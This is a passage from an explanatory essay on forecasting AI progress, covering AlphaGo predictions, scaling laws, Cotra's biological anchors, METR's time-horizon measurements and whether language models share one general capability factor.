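By then the crowd had gone too far the other way. Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* ended at 25%, or about 9% per game. That implies a 400-point Elo lead for AlphaGo, the same lead that the forum's figures had given Lee a few days earlier. Lee won the fourth game, in which, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), he played a brilliant 78th move and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. A single game is weak evidence about a 9% estimate, but the swing shows how little anyone knew about AlphaGo's strength.

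### The Go question in the 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. The median answer to a question about Go was 17.6 years, or roughly the start of 2034. Someone who sees only that number could easily conclude that researchers had failed to notice AlphaGo, which had beaten Lee two months before the survey began.

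The item asked when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The question text gave estimates of 50,000 games for Lee's lifetime and perhaps a hundred million for AlphaGo. The 42 researchers who answered were forecasting learning efficiency, which Chollet later made central to his definition of intelligence. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero still needed 4.9 million games, about a hundred times the estimate for Lee.

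The same researchers expected faster progress on games with no limit on practice. Their median forecast was 3.6 years for winning the World Series of Poker and 8.8 years for beating professional testers at every Atari game. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a later survey in the same series, counts poker as achieved in July 2019, slightly earlier than forecast, and Atari in March 2020, about five years earlier than forecast. But the 2016 group's answers implied that about four of their milestones, with a range of one to seven, would be met by January 2022. Only those two were, so the researchers were not too cautious overall, at least on this small count.

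### How much of the jump was hardware?

Brundage argued that AlphaGo looked like a sudden leap partly because people compared it with programs that ran on far less hardware. DeepMind's paper rated many versions of AlphaGo. The smallest used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, and Brundage judged it only slightly stronger than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program on record. These two versions differed only in hardware, but the smallest was rated about 2,200, an amateur level, and the largest well over 3,000, a professional level. By the Elo formula, the largest should have beaten the smallest in about 99 games out of 100.

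Brundage made the same adjustment for people and data. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, several of them Go experts, compared with one or two people at Facebook. It also had a large collection of human games to train on. Persson (2016), a Go programmer replying to DeepMind's announcement on a mailing list, also noticed how much the design used traditional computer-Go expertise. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that it wasn't obvious whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

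Brundage then made his own forecast. DeepMind had run its tests at two seconds a move. He extrapolated the relationship between graphics chips and Elo to the equivalent of five minutes a move, about 150 times as much computation, and got a rating of around 3,500, which was Lee's level. He published this on the eve of the match and gave AlphaGo "a very good chance". His forecast was a better guide than the 0.7% chance implied by the October rating.

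Hardware can't be the whole explanation. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo's networks, without search, played about as well as the best earlier programs did with it. *AlphaGo*, an archive of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces part of a later debate about forecasting AI from computing power. In that debate, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether alpha-beta pruning, Deep Blue's method, could ever match AlphaGo with a reasonable amount of extra compute. Mark Xu replied that every algorithm has a range in which more compute makes it better, with steeply diminishing returns above that. Computer Go barely improved from 2000 to 2006, which fits his description well. AlphaGo's designers found a method that could benefit from more compute than earlier methods could, and Google paid for the hardware.

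This also limits how useful Brundage's adjustment is in advance. Someone in 2014 could have drawn the adjusted trend only by guessing that a large company would put a big team and hundreds of chips into Go. Brundage does cite a gathering of game-AI specialists, about a year before the result, who agreed that a concerted effort by a company such as Google could speed up progress.

Brundage also drew a lesson from the hardware tests about the range of human ability. If extra chips alone could take a program from amateur to professional, that range might be quite narrow, and machines might pass through it quickly. But AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, estimates that computers took about 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman at chess and over 30 years at Go. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* acknowledges that the early Go record is shaky because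 programs rarely played in human tournaments. The two observations can both be true, because the range was narrow for a program that already had the right method and could simply add chips, but researchers took decades to find that method.

### Why so little carried over

Go is hard for people, but it has almost every feature that makes a task easy for a machine to learn. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI*, an essay responding to the 2017 system, lists these features: the whole position is visible, nothing depends on chance, the rules are exact, games take little computation to simulate, and the result is easy to score. The only real difficulty, according to the essay, is the huge number of possible moves.

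These features matter because they gave AlphaGo Zero unlimited practice. Its simulator was perfect, since a simulated game of Go is a real game of Go. It could play millions of games in days and use the rules to determine who had won each one. A program learning to negotiate contracts has no simulator that can show how a real supplier would respond to an offer. It can't conduct a million negotiations in an afternoon, and the flaw in a bad contract may not show up for years.

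In *AlphaGo*, a 2016 thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the cortex uses similar circuitry for vision and most other thinking, so if neural networks had mastered both images and Go, superhuman performance at everything might be close. Another replied that a laptop uses the same circuitry for a spreadsheet and a video game, so shared circuitry doesn't make two tasks alike.

A third objection was that the argument "proves too much". When programs mastered checkers and chess, people could have said that search was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained. Chess and Go players use the same kind of brain, yet chess programs didn't lead to strong Go programs. A win at one game therefore can't settle the question, though this example doesn't prove that neural networks would stall in the same way.

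AlphaGo's defenders could fairly reply that its method carried over to AlphaZero and MuZero, even though its network didn't. Even the 2017 essay describes neural networks and self-play as more general than Deep Blue's hand-written rules. The essay's outlook for later progress was also too pessimistic. It described Dota 2, a video game in which players can't see the whole map, as "far beyond our grasp", but OpenAI's program beat the world champions at it in April 2019.

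Brundage had already described the limit of this reply. He wrote that progress so far was toward "general approaches for building narrow systems". A general approach for building general systems would need transfer, meaning that training on one task improves performance on others, and he thought transfer had "yet to have its Atari/AlphaGo moment". He suggested that forecasters measure how general a trained system is separately from how general the method behind it is. He also asked whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced a personal assistant with strong language skills, trained partly on the company's enormous datasets. He said this was difficult to answer, and a Go program's rating could not have helped him answer it.

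### AlphaGo Zero's compute as a milestone

In 2018 some forecasters tried to draw a more general lesson from the Go results by looking at how much computing they required. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, or roughly tenfold each year, since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked when this growth would reach a level that might be enough for AGI. One of his milestones combined a human brain with AlphaGo Zero's slow learning:

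1. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to overtake the version that beat Lee Sedol.
2. At an hour a game, a person would need nearly 300 years to play that many.
3. A middling estimate for simulating a human brain is 10¹⁸ operations a second.
4. Running that simulation for 300 years takes about 10²⁸ operations.

If the trend had continued, the largest training run would have passed this level in about 2023. Carey doubted that it could continue for long, because within five or six years a single run would have cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP.

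He also gave reasons why the 10²⁸ milestone could be too low or too high. General intelligence probably requires more examples than Go does, which would make it too low. But an AGI might start with existing knowledge, as the original AlphaGo did when it learned from human games and needed about a tenth as many examples. Simulating a brain may also take far more computation than the brain itself uses. Either of these would make the figure too high.

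The biggest problem is the estimate of the brain's computing power. The figures Carey used run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, so the milestone could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²³ to about 10³⁵ operations. That range is too wide to rule out much, since GPT-3, at roughly 3 × 10²³, was already at the bottom of it in 2020 and nobody could hope to reach the top for decades.

GPT-3 also shows that a count of operations doesn't measure breadth. Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero converts to about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. On OpenAI's trend, the largest run of May 2020 should have used roughly 400 times as many, but GPT-3 used less than twice as many. With about the same amount of computing, OpenAI had trained a network with far more breadth than DeepMind's because the two networks trained on different data.

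## Forecasting a single model that does many tasks

AlphaGo's rating measured one ability, so a forecaster could plot it and extend the line. A language model has no such rating. One training run determined GPT-3's scores on 42 benchmarks and its performance on thousands of tasks that nobody had tested. A forecaster who drew a separate trend line for each task would ignore that performance on all of them depends on the same weights.

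Forecasters therefore often split the problem in two. First they predict the model from its inputs, mainly the size of the network, the amount of training text and the computing power. Then they predict what such a model could do, which has turned out to be much harder.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its inputs. Loss is the average of the pre-training penalty, −log p, over a body of text, usually text the model hasn't trained on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this formula to the results:

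L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens.

- E, or 1.69, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is".
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network. Doubling the number of weights cuts this term by about 21%.
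- B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite training text. Doubling the number of tokens cuts it by about 18%.

A forecaster can, for example, apply the formula to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla took roughly the same amount of compute to train, but had only 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

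Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937

The formula correctly predicts a lower loss for the smaller model, Chinchilla. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on most of DeepMind's tests, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. But the formula doesn't show how much a 0.056 drop in loss should raise an exam score.

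The constants are also less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper and found that the published formula fitted it poorly. They refitted the same three-term formula and estimated E at about 1.82.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used a scaling law to predict the model's final loss on the company's internal code, which wasn't in the training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula as L = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C is training compute, and c is the loss that more compute can't remove. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls as compute rises. OpenAI fitted the formula to smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

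The researchers also tried to predict how well GPT-4 would write code. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a model solves if its code passes the tests. They set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. They then extrapolated the pass rate for each group from those models, which had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were fairly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

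This is impressive, but OpenAI was reporting on its own forecast. It didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. It also chose a task on which smaller models already had some success.

The same report describes a task for which a trend line would have given the wrong forecast. The model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, in cases where a wise bet lost or a foolish one won. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse because they tended to judge the bet by its result. GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly. There is a separate dispute about whether abilities often appear suddenly like this.

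Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, measured the problem more systematically. He predicted scores on a collection of difficult, varied tasks for models trained with ten times as much compute as the models used for the fit. His forecasts of the average score were off by about 6 percentage points, while the typical error on an individual task was 18 points. Errors on different tasks partly cancel out in an average, so a forecaster may have a good idea of how capable the next model will be overall without knowing whether it will be able to do a particular task, such as checking a contract.

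Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, include scaling laws among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value, noting the laws' "empirical regularity" in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. OpenAI has since proposed loss as a public measure of progress. According to Zvi's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #197*), it published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.937 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

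Scaling laws treat all text as one task, so they assume very little about generality. The average loss can fall because the model has become better at law, chess notation or spelling. Anyone who infers broad ability from a lower loss is also assuming that the improvement is spread over the tasks they care about.

### Biological anchors

A forecaster who wants a date for general AI also needs to know how much compute would be enough. Carey had tried to work this out in 2018 from the brain and AlphaGo Zero. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a much more detailed version in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An anchor is a biological quantity that gives a starting point for the estimate. Her calculation has five steps:

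1. Estimate the brain's computing power. Cotra's middle estimate was 10¹⁵ operations a second, and she assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many.
2. Estimate the compute needed to train such a model. She used six anchors, shown in the table below, and gave each a probability.
3. Reduce that requirement each year as researchers find better algorithms. She assumed it would halve every two to three years.
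4. Estimate how much compute a developer could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1% of GDP.
5. For each year, find the probability that the affordable compute exceeds the required compute.

| Anchor | Training compute is similar to | Weight |
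|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain uses while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations before adjustments | 5% |
| Short horizon | A large neural network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
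| Evolution | What all animal brains have used since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these would be enough. For the three horizon anchors, she estimated training compute by multiplying the operations per second of thinking by the length of each training example in seconds and by the number of examples. A task with feedback after nine hours therefore takes about a thousand times as much training compute as one with feedback after 30 seconds. Her median date was around 2050, though small changes to the weights could move it by years.

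Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that a figure for one is almost useless for estimating the other. A brain uses about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also pointed to earlier failures, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction, based on the brain's computing power, of human-level machines by about 2010. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from methods that nobody yet knew, which would change the compute requirement by an unknown amount.

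Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten discussed the dispute in 2022. One found the argument about unknown methods convincing but drew the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky, because if general AI needs an idea nobody has had, it could come later than a compute forecast suggests. Another questioned Cotra's use of a comparison between a honeybee and DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft to support the anchors. The two use similar amounts of computation and supposedly seem about equally impressive. The reader asked, "Impressive at what?" A honeybee flies, navigates and finds food, while the program plays one video game, so the comparison ignores breadth.

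### Which of Cotra's numbers look wrong

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress looks furthest off. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over five years, halving every eight months cuts the requirement to about 1/180, compared with a quarter if it halves every two and a half years. Using the paper's rate would bring Cotra's dates forward a lot, but that rate is based on how well models predict text, and progress towards transformative AI may not follow it.

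The 2025 paper *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that a single rate of algorithmic progress is too simple. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested important inventions from the same period on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold gain implied by the earlier work. They attribute much of the difference to changes that help more as compute grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If they are right, forecasters can't simply multiply the gains from better algorithms and bigger computers, because slower growth in compute would also slow the gains from algorithms.

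In the 2022 discussion, one of the blog's readers doubted that researchers find better algorithms mainly when better hardware makes them useful. The reader argued that if modern algorithms also work better on old computers, a shortage of ideas must have kept researchers from using them decades ago. The 2025 results weaken this argument for language models, since many of the best ideas would have helped much less on the computers of 2012.

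In a 2022 update, Cotra gave more weight to short horizons, partly because AI that automated AI research would be transformative and much of that research is programming, where feedback comes quickly.

More recent evidence also shows that progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, was confident this had happened at Anthropic. Outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

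Nobody can yet test the most important number, the amount of compute that transformative AI requires. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test the assumptions of influential compute models and compare their predictions with results, as scientists do with climate models. Yudkowsky was right that a change in methods can make a compute forecast badly wrong. But so far, the breadth of language models has come from training large neural networks by gradient descent, which is close to what Cotra assumed.

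Her method makes the strong assumption that a network with enough compute will have a brain's range of abilities if developers train it on suitable tasks. Another Astral Codex Ten reader asked what the training data for such a network would look like. Text, which developers use to train language models, turned out to be a partial answer.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures finished models rather than the inputs used to build them. It gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do the same tasks. A task's length is the typical time taken by the professionals who succeed. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's speed, and an AI system usually finishes the tasks it can do several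 times faster than a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers run the system six times on each task, check for cheating and fit a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the probability of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula with a task in place of the opponent, and the task's "rating" is the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it.

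If a model has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and β is, for illustration, 0.6, the model should succeed 77% of the time on an 80-minute task, which is two halvings shorter. Its 80% horizon is only about 65 minutes. This gap helps explain why Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks of about half an hour, even though the best 50% horizons were already several hours.

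In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes. The doubling time follows in three steps:

1. The horizon grew by a factor of 320/60 = 5.33.
2. That is log₂ 5.33 = 2.415 doublings.
3. The releases were 273 days apart, and 273/2.415 is about 113 days.

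Two models are a weak basis for a trend. METR's uncertainty ranges are 32 to 106 minutes for the older model and 170 to 729 for the newer one. If the older model were at the top of its range and the newer one at the bottom, the doubling time would be about 400 days. The opposite case would give about 60 days. Both are unlikely, because a task set that is too easy or too hard tends to shift both estimates in the same direction.

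Fitting a line to more models helps, but the result depends on the starting year. METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the period from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The result also depends on the tasks. Switching to the new set of tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, which made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster. METR then corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the January figures are no longer its best estimates.

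### Running out of long tasks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast the longest measured horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end. Because progress might have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called these numbers "much too conservative". By then METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

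The range around that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A test can't measure a horizon precisely if it has few tasks the model fails, and only 31 of METR's 228 tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the others. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts that model's horizon at the 80% level at about four hours.

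METR has since added harder tasks, and it published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities still follow an exponential trend, but models are weaker where the work requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

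The unit of measurement is also a problem, because the logistic curve assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose as task length went from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier years may reflect how little difficulty rose in the 2-to-30-minute range. The rise from 60 to 320 minutes lies beyond that range, so the problem affects the 113-day estimate less.

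### How far the time horizon carries over

METR lists several limits of its work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can score the results. The people it times are new to each task, like recent hires, and someone who knew the project would often be faster. AI systems also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

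Even within software, a task's length is only a rough guide to whether a model will succeed. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes under METR's original estimate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Its success rate on most of these tasks was therefore close to 0% or 100%, far from the 50% that a forecaster might estimate from length alone.

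METR tested other kinds of work in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), mostly by applying its method to existing benchmarks. On programming, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer on screen, by clicking and typing, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR doubted that task length was always a suitable measure for answering questions about videos.

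These results support a limited kind of generality. Many abilities were improving exponentially at the same time, but a forecaster couldn't use the level in one domain to predict the level in another. At a doubling time of four months, a 40-fold gap means a delay of about 21 months, and a 100-fold gap about 27. Many of the task lengths were rough estimates, because the people who built these benchmarks hadn't timed anyone doing the tasks.

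Data from AI companies' own work shows a similar problem. Naam calculates that AI systems reach 80% success on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Common estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times longer. Those time horizons are partly extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figure, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster than the people METR times. That could explain much of the gap, though probably not all of it.

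The OpenAI data also shows that success varied much more by kind of work than by task length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the October figure was 35%, which is 11 points lower. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Some of that gap may come from length, since monitoring tasks could be shorter.

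Using a time horizon means assuming that one scale of difficulty, the time a person needs, works well enough across the tasks being measured. That is a reasonable approximation for well-defined software work. To use a time horizon to forecast general AI, someone would have to show that models' scores on software tasks also predict their scores on other kinds of work.

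## One general ability or many separate skills

Models that do well on one type of benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' results on about 15 benchmarks using rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types.

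All these scores could reflect a single ability, or models could have many separate skills that developers happen to improve at the same time. The difference matters to forecasters because, in the second case, a skill that developers neglect would stop improving while the others continued to improve.

### What a general factor is

Suppose five models take four benchmarks, with these invented scores:

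| Model | Maths | Coding | Law | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 26 | 42 | 48 | 35 |
| B | 24 | 42 | 56 | 58 | 45 |
| C | 44 | 56 | 52 | 68 | 55 |
| D | 48 | 52 | 72 | 88 | 65 |
| E | 60 | 74 | 78 | 88 | 75 |
| Average | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 55 |

We can try to predict all 20 scores from one number per model, its average. Each prediction is the benchmark's average plus the difference between the model's average and the overall average of 55. For model D on coding, this gives 50 + (65 − 55) = 60. D scored 52, so the prediction is 8 points too high.

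The squares of the 20 errors add up to 400. If we had ignored the differences between models and predicted the benchmark's average every time, the total would have been 4,400. One number per model therefore explains 1 − 400/4,400, or 91%, of the variation.

A general factor is a single dimension like this one that explains most of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. Researchers usually calculate each benchmark's weight from the scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation, then finds further sums, called components, that explain what is left. Factor analysis is similar but also allows for measurement error in each benchmark.

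A strong general factor doesn't mean the models are broad. If none of the five could play chess at all, a chess benchmark would add no variation, and the general factor would look just as strong.

### Why researchers have found different numbers of factors

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they needed three factors, not one, to account for the results. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and "language modelling" (predicting ordinary text), which together explained 82% of the variation. With only 29 models, the statistical fit was poor.

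A year later, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that three components explained about 97% of the variation in models' scores on standard benchmarks. The largest was roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, so they called it general capability. The other two emphasised reasoning and programming. Among models of the same design but different sizes, the components rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ilić and Gignac (2024) reported a single factor that explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models.

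The *ADELE technical blog* treats these conflicting results as a sign that researchers haven't yet tested a wide enough range of abilities. The choice of tasks and models clearly affected Burnell's result. Four of the 27 tasks measured little except text prediction, and the sample mixed models that were only pre-trained with models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which helps explain why text prediction came out as a separate factor. Leaving out either the four tasks or the fine-tuned models might have eliminated that factor.

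Scores on even unrelated benchmarks will also correlate if the models come from many different years, because early models do badly at everything and later ones do well at everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured this effect with 19 models that had scores on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, coding and graduate-level science. One component explained 90% of the variation in scores. He then fitted a trend over time to each benchmark and analysed only how far each model was above or below the trend. One component still explained 77% of the variation, so most of the general factor is not due to later models being better.

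Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened. On four of the benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. However, the 64% comes from just four models, and he accepts that he can't confirm the change statistically.

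His evidence for specialised abilities beneath the general factor is mixed. After he removed the general component, 7 of the 10 pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated, which he interprets as a sign of specialisation. But the method produces negative correlations by itself. In the invented table, each model's errors add up to zero, so a model that beats its prediction on one benchmark must fall short on another. With five benchmarks of roughly equal weight, this pushes the average correlation to about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are better evidence. Models that beat their predictions at competition maths also tended to do so at graduate science, and the same was true of school maths and coding.

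Model size can create a general factor, just as release dates can. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 question types from one collection of difficult tasks. The average correlation between them fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of the number of weights. One factor explained 72% of the variation that the question types shared. The thesis describes this factor as apparently a proxy for size, which seems too strong because size explained less than half of the differences between models on it.

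The number of factors also depends partly on a technical choice unrelated to how the models work. When Kearns assumed that scores rise with ability along an S-curve instead of a straight line, the factor split into three, which explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. This happened even without any information about size.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that one number per model is enough and estimates that number from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method because benchmarks don't last. Once most new models score close to 100%, a benchmark can't show which is better, and a forecaster has to start again with a harder one. Their formula puts old and new benchmarks on the same scale:

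score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Elo ratings and METR's time horizons use the same S-curve.

For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and an illustrative α of 3, GPT-4's estimated capability of 1.60 gives a predicted score of σ(−1.2), or 23%. GPT-5's estimated capability of 2.65 gives σ(1.95), or 88%.

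A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. It uses no information about release dates or training compute.

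The predictions depend only on the gap between C and D, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of the unit is also arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The right-hand column below shows the paper's estimates rescaled in this way. It uses the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Epoch's published values may differ slightly.

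| Model | Estimated capability, December 2025 | Approximate ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 127 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 129 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 |
| o1, high setting | 2.28 | 141 |
| o3, high setting | 2.51 | 147 |
| GPT-5, high setting | 2.65 | 150 |

The best models gained about 0.55 units, or roughly 13 ECI points, a year over the whole period, though progress was faster after April 2024. To check whether this rate depended on their choice of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues re-estimated it 100 times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time. The median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

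Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that companies had trained their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report than on those they don't, equal to two or three months of progress. This gap could easily be due to chance. The check can't rule out a bias that affects both groups, and Ho and colleagues think the whole collection of benchmarks probably leans towards maths and reasoning.

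A single number per model predicts scores well on most benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. But some of its errors followed a pattern. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, and fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

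Greg Burnham's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, examined what remains after removing general capability. It covered benchmarks from 2023 onwards and used similar models' results to fill in missing scores. The general component explained only about half of the variation. Models scored high on the next component if they did well at carrying out tasks on a computer but poorly at vision and very hard maths. Burnham called this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on.

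### Perfect correlation without a shared ability

Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

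A small example shows why. Suppose a developer spends x on maths training and y on legal training, and neither kind of training helps with the other subject:

Maths score = 20 + 10x

Law score = 30 + 5y

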